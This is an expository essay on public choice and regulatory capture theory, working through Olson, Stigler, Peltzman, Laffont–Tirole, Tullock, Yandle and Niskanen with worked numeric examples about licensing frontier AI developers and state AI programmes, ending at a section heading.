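# Public choice and regulatory capture arguments against trusting states with advanced AI

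## What the argument claims and what would count as evidence

Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as people in markets do. Economists and political scientists developed it in the second half of the twentieth century, mainly in the United States, and used it to explain why governments so often adopt tariffs, licences and subsidies that benefit a few people at the expense of many. One of its best-known ideas is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. Recently, writers on artificial intelligence have applied both ideas to the choice of an AI steward, meaning whoever is responsible for keeping advanced AI safe, whether by regulating it, buying it or building it.

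The usual case for making the state the steward of advanced AI is that developers compete for customers and investors, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. The public choice reply is that states are run by people with careers, budgets and elections to think about, and that the companies with the most at stake will work hard to influence them. On this view, a government in charge of AI would put the interests of the leading developers, its own agencies or its political leaders ahead of safety. Both sides accept that officials sometimes fall short, but they disagree about how far and how often, and about whether any other steward would do better.

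### The public interest view and the objection to it

In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), the legal scholar Richard Posner describes the older view of regulation, which holds that governments regulate because the public demands the correction of inefficient or unfair markets. *A New Economic Theory of Regulation*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, dates this kind of regulation in the United States to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads in the interests of the farmers and small businesses that shipped goods on them.

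The economic reasoning owes most to Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who studied what are now called externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A new factory spoils its neighbourhood, and the owner pays nothing for the damage. A lighthouse helps ships whose owners contribute nothing to its upkeep. Markets left alone therefore produce too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what benefits them, and a tax, a subsidy or a rule can in principle correct this. An unsafe AI model fits the pattern because its developer collects the revenue but bears only part of any damage.

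Pigou trusted governments less than many of his followers did. The historian of economics Medema (2006) recounts in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"* that Pigou thought market failure made only a "prima facie case" for state action. One still had to ask whether a given government, at a given time, was competent and honest enough to act well and could resist powerful interests. Pigou suggested handing regulation to specialised commissions whose members would serve long terms, away from electoral pressure. Hantke-Domas, in *The public interest theory of regulation*, even doubts that the public interest theory ever existed as such, and notes that the version its critics described resembles ordinary welfare economics. The critics thus partly invented the naive belief in benevolent government that they argued against.

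The general objection comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice, compared three ways of organising any activity: individuals acting alone, voluntary agreements among the people affected, and collective decisions by government. Each has costs for the individual, made up of the harm other people do to him and the trouble of reaching agreement with them. Under any voting rule short of unanimity, a majority can impose a decision that the minority would never have accepted, so government creates external costs too. An externality is therefore not enough to justify state action, because the state's handling of it may cost more than the original harm. State action can also be justified where private contracts could remove the harm, if government would do so at lower cost. The comparison can thus favour the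 state, as Buchanan and Tullock think it does for traffic lights and policing.

A later example shows how voters can reject an efficient policy even when they are fully informed. *Market Failure and Political Failure* (Buchanan, 1988) imagines a polluting industry whose product voters may tax. A third of the voters buy the product, a third suffer from the pollution, and a third do neither. Everyone votes for their own financial advantage. Economists can identify the efficient tax, which makes buyers pay for the damage their purchases cause. But the buyers want no tax, the sufferers want a tax so high that production stops, and the unaffected voters want the tax that raises the most money, because they expect a share of it. The revenue-maximising tax wins, because the sufferers join the unaffected voters to defeat the option of no tax, and the buyers join the unaffected voters to defeat prohibition.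 The efficient tax loses to it as well, since the buyers vote with the unaffected group if the efficient tax is higher than the revenue-maximising one, and the sufferers do if it is lower.

Buchanan concluded that political correction of market failure was unlikely to reach the efficient result. Such correction can still improve on the untaxed market. If the efficient tax is higher than the revenue-maximising one, the vote leaves people closer to the ideal than they were without a tax. If it is lower, the vote cuts production too far, which may or may not be worse than having no tax. The example also depends on its premise about motives, since voters or officials who care about the pollution for its own sake would vote differently. How many such people there are is an empirical question.

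### Why a few firms can outweigh the public

Self-interest alone does not explain why firms should beat citizens, who have far more votes. The usual explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest. Before this, it had seemed obvious that they would.

Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to each of four AI companies and costs each of 100 million people $4, so the total gains and losses are both $400 million. If lobbying for the rule costs $20 million, any one company could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $80 million ahead. A counter-campaign at the same price would save the public $400 million, but no citizen will spend $20 million to save $4, and most would not spend an afternoon reading the draft rule. Each also knows that if others defeat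 the rule, he will keep his $4 without having helped.

Under Olson's condition, a member of a group will pay alone for a common benefit if his share of the group's gain (F) is larger than the cost (C) divided by the group's total gain (V), or F > C/V. In the example, C/V is 20/400, or one twentieth. Each company's share of its group's gain is one quarter, which easily meets the condition, but each citizen's share is one hundred-millionth, which does not.

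Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain even by paying the whole cost, as the four companies would. In an "intermediate" group, no member would pay alone, but there are few enough members to notice who contributes, and the group may or may not act. A "latent" group is so large that no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and it will act only if its members have some reason other than the common goal. In the 1960s, the American Medical Association gave doctors such a reason by helping them defend malpractice suits and publishing journals they needed, and its political power was a by-product of those services.

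The campaign for the four companies' rule is rent-seeking, which means spending effort or money to win a privilege from government instead of producing something of value. The rule moves $400 million from one set of people to another, and the $20 million spent to obtain it creates nothing. The Chicago economist George Stigler built the same imbalance between concentrated gains and scattered losses into a model of regulation in 1971.

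Popular versions of Olson's argument tend to leave out its limits. Olson applied it to questions of special importance to one industry. He considered business as a whole a latent group like any other, and thought that its two general federations in the United States had no more power than the main organisations of workers, doctors or farmers. The companies that build frontier models, the most generally capable AI models at the time or those close to them, are few enough to make up a privileged group. But they do not always want the same rule, and on many questions they face other organised industries as well as scattered citizens. Citizens are not always passive either. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's model, admits that it has no place for public interest campaigners. ProMarket, an online publication on economics and regulation, cites the influence of Greenpeace and the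 Sierra Club on environmental rules as an example that the model does not easily explain.

### Three roles for the state and three suspicions

Most of this theory was developed to describe the state as a regulator that writes and enforces rules for private companies. A state can also buy AI and attach safety conditions to its contracts, or develop advanced models in its own laboratories or through a national project. One government may do several of these at once.

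There are also different suspicions about whom the state will serve. One is that it will serve incumbents, the firms already established in a market, which here are usually the leading AI developers. Olson's logic applies to this suspicion. Another is that the state will serve its own agencies. The economist William Niskanen made this worry precise with his hypothesis of budget maximization, that heads of agencies seek the largest budget they can get. The third is that the state will serve its political leaders, who may use their power over AI companies to reward friends, punish critics or collect favours. The subtitle of the review that dates American regulation to 1887, "Rent Extraction Rather than Rent Creation", describes this last possibility well, since a politician can profit by threatening a firm with a costly rule and then holding it back.

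| Suspicion | State as regulator | State as buyer | State as builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| It serves incumbents | Rules that shut out rivals, or rules too weak to bind | Contracts that suit one supplier | Dependence on a few contractors for chips, staff and data centres |
| It serves its own agencies | Rules that justify more staff and money | Purchases that enlarge the agency | Projects that continue after they have failed |
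| It serves its political leaders | Selective enforcement and threats | Contracts as reward or punishment | Direct control of a powerful system |

The suspicion about incumbents applies most strongly to the state as regulator or buyer, and the other two suspicions apply most strongly to the state as builder. A state that builds its own models depends less on private developers, but it has to supervise itself, and its leaders control the technology directly. Proof that companies capture regulators is therefore a poor argument against a state laboratory, and a record of wasteful state projects is a poor argument against a licensing law.

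### What capture means and how to prove it

People who dislike a regulator's decision often call the regulator captured. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) tries to give the word a stricter meaning. Under its definition, capture exists when the regulated industry intentionally and actively turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way an agency applies it.

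They call capture weak if the public still gains from the regulation compared with having none, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's closing chapter in the same book, defines the net benefit as the regulation's benefits, minus its costs, minus the loss due to capture. Suppose a safety rule has benefits of $10 billion and costs of $4 billion. If industry influence destroys $3 billion of value, the public is still $3 billion ahead and capture is weak. If it destroys $7 billion, the public is $1 billion worse off and capture is strong. By this test, a regulator that constantly gives way to industry may still be worth keeping if it reduces a large enough danger. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even a badly compromised regulator might pass.

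Capture can also be protective or corrosive. Protective capture adds or shapes rules to keep competitors out, for example by requiring a licence that only the largest developers can afford. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or prevents rules that would bind the industry. The early theorists worried mostly about the protective form, but Moss and Carpenter think the corrosive form is now probably more common, partly because so much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and costs firms money without shielding them from rivals. They also suspect that strong capture is rare. Removing rules may help against protective capture, but against corrosive capture it would give incumbents more of what they wanted, and a new agency with firmer powers may be the better remedy.

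Carpenter and Moss argue that establishing capture requires an account of the public interest that critics could in principle show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry's deliberate action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would in time come to see things as the railroads did. The letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, contains an interested observer's prediction and no evidence of what the commission did. In 1927 American regulators refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which suited the existing stations. Later writers attributed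 the decision to the stations' quiet influence, but Moss and Jonathan Decker found no sign of improper pressure, and found that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

The standard is demanding, and those who proposed it accept that it may miss real cases, since firms seldom write down an intention to harm the public. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline market, as perhaps the closest to a proven case, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did falls short. Failing to meet the standard therefore doesn't show that capture was absent.

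People disagree about what the public interest in AI is. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 14 different goals for AI regulation from 17 expert interviews. Prevention of harm came up in 15 interviews and no other goal in more than seven, so safety is the least controversial standard, though a rule that improves safety may still hurt competition or innovation. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that an agency can instead be measured against the statutes it is supposed to carry out. That works only where a legislature has passed a sufficiently clear statute.

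The definition covers industry influence but not the other two suspicions. An agency that expands for its own sake is not captured in this sense, nor is a government that punishes a company for criticising the president. A fair test of those suspicions would have the same structure, but with the official's own action and advantage in place of the industry's.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

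Experiments come closest to isolating motives. A researcher can ask people, sometimes real officials, to choose between their own gain and a common benefit, and vary one condition at a time. But the stakes are usually small and the setting artificial, so the results describe tendencies in people rather than the behaviour of an agency surrounded by lawyers, auditors and journalists.

Statistical studies cover many real decisions, but they can easily fall short of proving capture. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that generations of researchers have found associations between industry interests and official decisions but have had great difficulty demonstrating capture from them. The economist Roger Noll noted that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The more persuasive studies compare similar officials or firms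 under different incentives, such as regulators with and without a prospect of moving through the "revolving door" to jobs at the firms they regulate.

Official inquiries can often obtain emails and testimony that outside researchers would not see, so they can sometimes establish intent. But governments order these inquiries after disasters, and we cannot estimate how often regulators fail by looking only at disasters.

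Lobbying records show who met whom and who spent what, but not whether regulators acted differently as a result. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* distinguishes lobbying from influence, which can only be inferred by estimating what regulators would have done without the lobbying. Interviews fill some of the gap with accounts of private dealings, but they depend on what interviewees report. Wei and colleagues also approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

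The most direct evidence is how governments treated AI companies in 2025 and 2026, but the cases are few and recent. A single decision, such as an order to restrict a model or cancel a contract, may be consistent with both a sincere concern for security and a wish to favour or punish a firm. Older state technology programmes have longer records. Auditors can establish what a programme cost and what it delivered, and a criminal conviction can establish that an official took money. But a project may have run late and over budget only because its planners were too optimistic, and private projects run late too.

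## Models of why regulators come to serve the firms they regulate

Olson's argument explains why four AI companies would pay for a lobbying campaign and 100 million citizens would not. It doesn't explain what the companies would ask for, why politicians would agree, or how much the companies would get. Economists have built several models to answer these questions, and the models are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical law.

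Suppose a country requires a licence from anyone who sells a frontier model. Each licensee must spend $50 million a year on tests, audits and security staff, whatever its size. Four incumbents each sell $10 billion of AI services a year, so the licence costs them 0.5% of their sales. A newcomer that expects to sell $200 million a year would have to spend a quarter of its sales on compliance, so it stays out. Without newcomers, each incumbent earns an extra $300 million a year, which leaves it $250 million better off after paying for compliance, a gain of $1 billion a year across the four.

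If the law instead exempts developers with sales below $500 million, newcomers enter, the extra $300 million disappears, and each incumbent is $50 million worse off than with no licence. The example ignores any accidents the licence might prevent, because each model can explain the firms' behaviour without them.

### Regulation as something an industry buys

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry". The article is the usual source for capture theory, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

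The state has something to offer industry because it alone may lawfully coerce people, for example by taxing them or forbidding a firm to trade. In return, an industry can give a political party the votes and resources it needs, through campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and publicity. Stigler also guessed that legislators receive part of their reward outside politics, which would explain why so many of them are lawyers. Every company needs lawyers, so it can hire a congressman's firm without appearing to bribe him.

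Voters could punish such deals, but they vote rarely and on many policies at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, and the people who mildly object to those favours do not form a coalition that will re-elect him. Competition between parties does limit what they can demand in return for favours, because an industry can support another party if one demands too much.

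Stigler listed four favours that an industry might seek from government. The most obvious is a subsidy, which for AI developers could be cheap public computing power. Another is control over the entry of rivals, as in the licence example. An industry may also want government to suppress substitutes for its product and encourage complements, which are products used along with it. Butter producers, for example, want less margarine and more bread. Companies that sell access to AI models might want limits on models that anyone can download, and cheaper electricity for data centres. The fourth favour is price-fixing, which helps even an industry closed to newcomers, because its existing members can still undercut one another.

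When Stigler wrote, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. The refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not admitted any new trunk airlines by the time he wrote.

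In this model, the four incumbents campaign for the licence and oppose the exemption. The exemption might still pass because, according to Stigler, politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler also expected slow official procedures and the demands of outsiders to reduce an industry's gains. These qualifications make the theory more realistic but harder to test, because it is consistent with the licence with or without the exemption unless someone first measures the small developers' political strength.

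The claim that industries acquire regulation in the first place has held up less well. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), Peltzman observes that the affected industries resisted the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. He still accepts that once a regulator exists, the industry will have a prominent part in what the regulator does.

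He had also watched an industry lose a favour it had held for decades. In 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted to let railways and trucking companies compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan, explaining that most members had truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. By 1975 Ford was president and wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months, and within five years everything on the committee's list was law. Meanwhile, inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress had tired of covering the losses of a bankrupt railway.

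### Why a politician sells only part of what the industry wants

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked how far a politician who wants to stay in office would go in favouring producers. The politician maximises political support, M, which depends on the consumer price, p, and the industry's profit, π. Support falls if the price rises while profit stays the same (M_p < 0), and grows if profit rises while the price stays the same (M_π > 0), where M_p and M_π are the partial derivatives of M. But the politician cannot choose price and profit separately, because profit depends on the price (π = f(p)).

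Raising the price by a dollar therefore changes support in two ways. It annoys consumers, which is worth M_p, and it adds f′(p) to profit, which is worth M_π f′(p). The politician goes on raising the price until the two effects cancel out:

M_p + M_π f′(p) = 0, or f′(p) = −M_p / M_π

The right-hand side of the second equation is positive, so f′(p) must be positive too. This means that at the politician's chosen price, a further increase would still add to profit. A monopolist would keep raising the price until f′(p) = 0, so the politician stops below the monopoly price. If the first dollar of increase above the competitive price, where profit is zero, wins more support from producers than it loses among consumers, he also sets the price above the competitive level, and capture is partial.

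Suppose an AI service costs $20 a month per subscriber to supply, and 100 − p million people subscribe at a monthly price of p dollars. Monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is (p − 20)(100 − p), which peaks at $1.6 billion when the price is $60. Raising the price by a dollar adds about 120 − 2p million dollars to profit. If a one-dollar rise loses the politician as much support as $40 million of profit gains him, he sets the price at $40, where 120 − 2p = 40, and the industry earns $1.2 billion. He would set it at $60 only if price rises lost him no support among consumers. If a one-dollar rise lost him as much support as $80 million of profit gains him, he would leave the price at $20.

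The regulator in the licence example controls entry, not prices, but a politician can balance the two sides in the same way when he sets the sales limit for the exemption. The incumbents want a limit of zero. Each increase admits more newcomers and lowers prices, which pleases users and small developers but annoys the incumbents, so the model predicts a limit between what the two sides want. Peltzman also showed that a politician gains by sparing whichever members of the losing side would react most strongly. We should therefore expect a partly captured legislature to exempt small firms, and we can infer little from the exemption about who shaped the rest of the law.

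Fixed compliance costs also lead a vote-seeking regulator to raise the price, because they make profit scarcer and each dollar of it then brings the regulator more support. Consumers therefore bear some of the burden. A monopolist setting its own price would leave it unchanged, since these costs do not vary with output. The calculation above gives every dollar of profit equal weight, so it omits this effect. If the compliance bill doubled to $100 million, the politician would tend to compensate the incumbents by exempting fewer newcomers.

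Peltzman expected regulation to favour producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms. He also thought that politicians had most to gain from regulating industries with fast-growing demand or falling costs, because there is more wealth to hand out. They gain less from regulating an industry of a few firms whose price already lies between the competitive and monopoly levels. Both descriptions fit AI, so it is unclear from the model whether politicians will want to regulate it. The model also leaves out safety. A politician who expects voters to blame him for an accident has a reason to make the rules stricter than prices and profits alone would suggest.

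### When a firm pays the regulator to keep quiet

Stigler and Peltzman said little about what happens when the regulator knows things that the legislature does not. Laffont and Tirole modeled this case in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; final version 1991), with a firm, an agency and a legislature. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The legislature pays the firm and the agency but doesn't know the firm's costs. The agency either discovers them or finds nothing, and it can hide evidence but cannot invent it.

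Suppose the government agrees to pay for the tests that the licence requires. They cost $30 million for a developer with good tools and $50 million for one with poor tools. If the legislature cannot tell which kind a developer is, and wants the tests done in either case, it has to pay $50 million, and a low-cost developer keeps $20 million as profit. The developer would lose this profit if the agency reported its true costs, so it will pay the agency up to $20 million to stay silent. A high-cost developer makes no such profit, so it pays the agency nothing.

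Firms usually reward regulators by means other than bribes. Laffont and Tirole mention future jobs, personal friendships, restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and help for the elected officials who influence it. These rewards are inefficient because firms spend more on them than they are worth to the recipients. If the developer has to spend $2 for every $1 of value that reaches the officials, $20 million buys favours worth only $10 million to them.

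The legislature can outbid the developer by giving the agency a reward of $10 million whenever it reports low costs. It can also reduce what the developer gains from the agency's silence. Instead of a flat $50 million, it could pay $25 million plus half of what the developer spends. The high-cost developer still breaks even. The low-cost developer receives $40 million and keeps $10 million, so it can now offer the officials favours worth no more than $5 million. But a developer that saves a dollar under this contract keeps only 50 cents, so it has less reason to economise. In the full model the legislature does both. When the agency reports that it has found nothing, the contract for a high-cost firm moves closer to "cost-plus", which refunds whatever the firm spends.

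If the legislature designs the contract well, nobody pays the regulator to stay silent. But the public pays for less efficient work, because the contract gives up some efficiency to remove the temptation. The absence of bribes and favours is therefore poor evidence that capture costs nothing.

The problem is worse when the gap between low and high costs is wide, when favours cost little to deliver, and when the government cannot do without the firm. If the legislature can refuse to deal with high-cost firms, a low-cost firm has no reason to pose as one. An agency that never learns anything has nothing to conceal in return for favours, so giving an AI testing office more expertise also gives firms more reason to capture it. The legislature still gains from the expertise, since it can pay $10 million for a truthful report and save $20 million.

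The same reasoning can apply to danger as well as cost. If the licensing office discovers that a model helps people plan cyberattacks, and fixing the problem would cost the developer $100 million in delays, the office's silence is worth $100 million to that developer. Exempt small developers have no reason to buy the office's silence, because it doesn't test their models, but the exemption leaves the public just as ignorant about those models.

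*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) presents a model that suggests why a firm may prefer to reward lenient regulators with lucrative jobs rather than money. Everyone can see the firm giving these jobs, which makes its promise to the next regulator more believable. De Chiara and Schwarz conclude that allowing or forbidding regulators to take such jobs based on what they reported is usually more efficient than a blanket ban.

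All these remedies need a legislature that wants to serve the public. Laffont and Tirole assume one, and admit that this is an oversimplification. If Stigler is right about legislators, no such legislature exists to write the better contract.

### What rivals spend to win a privilege

Economists once treated a protected firm's extra profit as a transfer from its customers to its owners that left society no poorer. Gordon Tullock objected in 1967 with a comparison to theft. Stolen goods still exist, but the thief's time, and the labor and materials used to make the owner's locks, could have produced something else. Firms that compete for government privileges use up resources in the same way. Tullock looks back on his part in the debate in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003).

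Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), coined the term "rent-seeking" and showed that how firms compete for import licences depends on how officials allocate them. Where officials allocated licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built factories they did not need. Where every applicant got the same fraction of what it asked for, too many small importers set up in business. Where officials decided case by case, firms moved to the capital, hired officials' relatives or paid bribes. Even bribes wasted some resources, because people spent years on education and job-hunting to get the posts that attracted them.

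Krueger roughly estimated that privileges of all kinds were worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. As the economist David Henderson points out, she did not estimate what share of that value people used up in pursuing the privileges.

Tullock later supplied a model that can give an answer. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, it expects to gain Vx/(x + Y) − x. It should go on spending until the last dollar raises the expected prize by exactly one dollar, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal rivals who all spend the same amount, Y is (n − 1)x, and the equation gives

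x = (n − 1)V/n²

Suppose the licensing law will require everyone to use one company's safety-testing system, and four incumbents are competing to have theirs chosen, which would be worth $1 billion to the winner. Each spends three sixteenths of the prize, or $187.5 million, for a total of $750 million. A one-in-four chance of winning is worth $250 million, so each expects to come out $62.5 million ahead. With two companies competing, the total would be $500 million, and with ten it would be $900 million.

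The calculation assumes that one firm wins everything and that the four firms value the prize equally, lobby equally well and are indifferent to risk. It also assumes that they choose their spending at the same time without colluding, and that the money produces nothing else of value. If one firm has a clear advantage in lobbying, total spending usually falls because its rivals have less reason to compete.

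The licence is a different kind of prize, because all four incumbents share it. Each gains $250 million whoever pays for the campaign, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. They might therefore spend far less than $750 million to obtain a law worth $1 billion. This could be one reason Tullock, according to Henderson, later came to think that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large. The exemption matters more to the incumbents than the licence does. Each gains $250 million from the licence if there is no exemption and loses $50 million if there is one, a difference of $300 million. The hardest lobbying may therefore be over the exemption, which most of the public never hears about.

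### Why safety advocates and incumbents can back the same rule

None of these models explains why the public would put up with a law that clearly helps four companies. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew quite a bit, and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would abolish costly rules.

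Yandle set out his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. It draws on American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or even know about each other. The Baptists supplied a public reason for the law, so politicians could please the bootleggers without defending them.

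Yandle thought that regulators went along because they wanted to minimise their own burdens, including the risk of making a mistake, the trouble of enforcement and the anger of legislators. A simple rule that applies to everybody keeps these burdens low and looks fair. American petrochemical plants, for example, had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction for much less money. A licence with identical requirements for every AI developer would appeal to regulators for the same reasons, even though it would be hardest on the smallest firms. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999), he calls his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

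The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere. It sees competition as the developers' motive. The lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Developers under such pressure may well want rules that raise their rivals' costs. But as Carpenter and Moss insist, a motive does not prove capture.

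The institute also argues that such a coalition produces the same result as if industry had lobbied directly for favourable laws, which goes further than the theory does. Advocates with any influence of their own will ask for terms that the incumbents dislike, such as outside testers or a power to stop a release, and the law may include some of them. Yandle's story doesn't show that Sunday closing was a bad policy, since it may have reduced drinking. Coalitions of this kind can also form against regulation. A developer that wants no safety rules can join people who sincerely believe that rules will slow medical research.

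In Laffont and Tirole's version of the idea, environmentalists can help a polluting firm keep its hidden profit. The firm wants the legislature not to know its costs so that it can keep this profit. Environmentalists want the same because a poorly informed legislature orders less output. This makes them "objective accomplices", and the better organised the environmentalists are, the more profit the firm keeps. This may no longer hold if the government can do without the firm's product, because stronger pressure can persuade the legislature to shut the firm down. The alliance also disappears when the government is buying cleaner production, because environmentalists then want the legislature to know how cheaply the firm can provide it. By analogy, advocates who want fewer frontier models built might gain if officials don't know how cheaply developers can make them safe, while advocates who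 want more safety testing would lose.

### What would count against each model

The models agree that incumbents will try to shape the licence, but they make different predictions about how and with what success.

| Model | Licence without an exemption | Licence with a small-firm exemption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation as a purchase | Incumbents campaign for it | Incumbents oppose it, or try to lower the sales limit | Costly rules regularly pass over the opposition of a few well-organised firms, help only a scattered public, and stay strict |
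| Partial capture | Incumbents get less protection than they want | The sales limit rises when users or small firms become more active politically | Incumbents get everything they want although voters care about prices, or public pressure makes no difference |
| Payment for silence | The office withholds findings that would cost licensees money | Silence concerns only the large developers | Officials with much to gain from industry disclose damaging findings as often as officials with nothing to gain |
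| Rent-seeking contest | Firms spend more when the terms are worth more to them | Incumbents spend heavily to remove the exemption | Spending does not vary with the value of the privilege |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Advocates and incumbents both support it | The coalition may break up | Such laws pass just as easily without one of the two groups |

Each of these models describes a tendency, so a single case would not refute any of them. If the incumbents opposed the licence, that would count against the idea that they bought it, but the regulator could still be captured. Firms that fail to stop a law can still weaken it afterwards, which would be corrosive capture.

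The exemption can help tell safety advocates from bootleggers if the legislature can draft it in more than one form. Incumbents and advocates may both oppose an exemption based on sales, since a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. If the exemption instead covers models that have passed a demanding test for dangerous abilities, advocates who trust the test have little reason to object, but incumbents who want protection from competition still have one, because a harmless model can take their customers.

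## Models of what officials want for themselves

In most models of capture, officials respond to what firms offer them. Officials would also care about their pay, their standing and the size of their staff even if no company lobbied them.

### Why an agency might produce twice as much as it should

The best-known model is William Niskanen's budget maximization. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) argued that heads of agencies want large budgets because reputation, power, perquisites and ease of management all grow with them. He thought public-spirited officials would want large budgets too, because they need money to carry out their reforms.

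An agency of this kind, which Niskanen called a bureau, promises the legislature a year's work in return for a year's budget, rather than selling its output by the unit. The agency knows what the work costs and what the legislature would pay, but the legislature doesn't know the costs. The agency can therefore make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the legislature will accept anything even slightly better than no service.

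Miller and Moe (1983) write the model with two curves in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. The benefit of Q units, which is also the most the legislature would pay for them, is B = aQ − bQ². The lowest cost of producing them is C = cQ + dQ². Each additional unit is worth less and costs more to produce than the one before.

An extra unit adds a − 2bQ to the benefit and c + 2dQ to the cost. The efficient output is the one at which these are equal:

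Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The agency goes further. It asks for the full benefit as its budget and keeps expanding until the budget only just covers the cost:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², so Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

This is exactly twice the efficient output.

Suppose a state AI programme buys computing power in blocks of 1,000 chips, with money in millions of dollars and a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1. The efficient purchase is 20 blocks, which cost $800 million and are worth $1.6 billion. The programme instead spends a budget of $2.4 billion on 40 blocks, which are worth the same amount, so the public gains no net benefit. The last block costs about $100 million and adds about $20 million of benefit.

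This expansion has a limit at Q = a/2b, which is 50 blocks here. The legislature's benefit stops growing at that point, so a larger programme would get a smaller budget. The agency can't reach the limit in this example, because 50 blocks would cost $3.5 billion and bring in only $2.5 billion. It can reach it when costs are low enough that a/2b is less than (a − c)/(b + d). If computing power became cheaper, with c = 10 and d = 0.5, the efficient purchase would be 30 blocks, but the programme would buy 50 for $1.75 billion and have $750 million left to waste.

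An auditor could find that waste, but would find none in the original example, where the programme, though twice the size it should be, spends every dollar on chips at the lowest possible cost.

Niskanen also noticed that an oversized agency benefits its suppliers. If the programme bids up the price of computing power, the average block costs $40 million when it buys 20 and $60 million when it buys 40. Chip makers and data centre owners then sell twice as much at a 50% higher price, so part of the public's loss is their profit. Niskanen expected suppliers to help an agency promote its work as a public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met whatever the cost. Officials and chip makers might both argue, for example, that the country must match a rival's computing power. They may be right, but they would have reason to say so even if they were wrong.

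### How a legislature can bargain

Miller and Moe found the legislature's behaviour in this model odd, because it tells the agency the most it would pay for each quantity and then lets the agency choose. They changed the bargain so that the legislature pays a price per unit and decides how many units to buy.

If the legislature reveals how many blocks it would buy at each price, the officials report the price that brings in the most money. In the example, that price is $50 million, and the legislature buys 25 blocks for $1.25 billion. If the legislature instead hides its demand, it can ask the officials how many blocks they could deliver at each possible price. Officials who want the largest budget promise as many blocks as the money will cover, which reveals the true average cost. The legislature then chooses 20 blocks, the efficient number, for $800 million.

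So officials who want the largest possible budget may not get it, and may even produce too little. With the cheaper computing power, a legislature that revealed its demand would still buy 25 blocks, although the efficient number would be 30. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* (1984) shows that the agency is sure to overproduce only if it can charge the legislature the full value of every unit.

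The outcome also depends on what happens if the legislature refuses the officials' offer. In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) admits that he had assumed a refusal would leave no budget at all, although he knew from his own time as a budget official that talks usually start from last year's figure. If refusing would leave the AI programme with 20 blocks for $800 million, no larger offer could both cover its costs and make the legislature better off. A new programme has no previous budget to fall back on, so its officials are in the strongest position when they first ask for money.

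Handing the work to one private contractor would not restore the efficient result, because a contractor seeking profit would restrict supply to keep the price up. In the example, if the legislature revealed its demand, the contractor would sell it about 13 blocks at $73 million each.

### From large budgets to spare money

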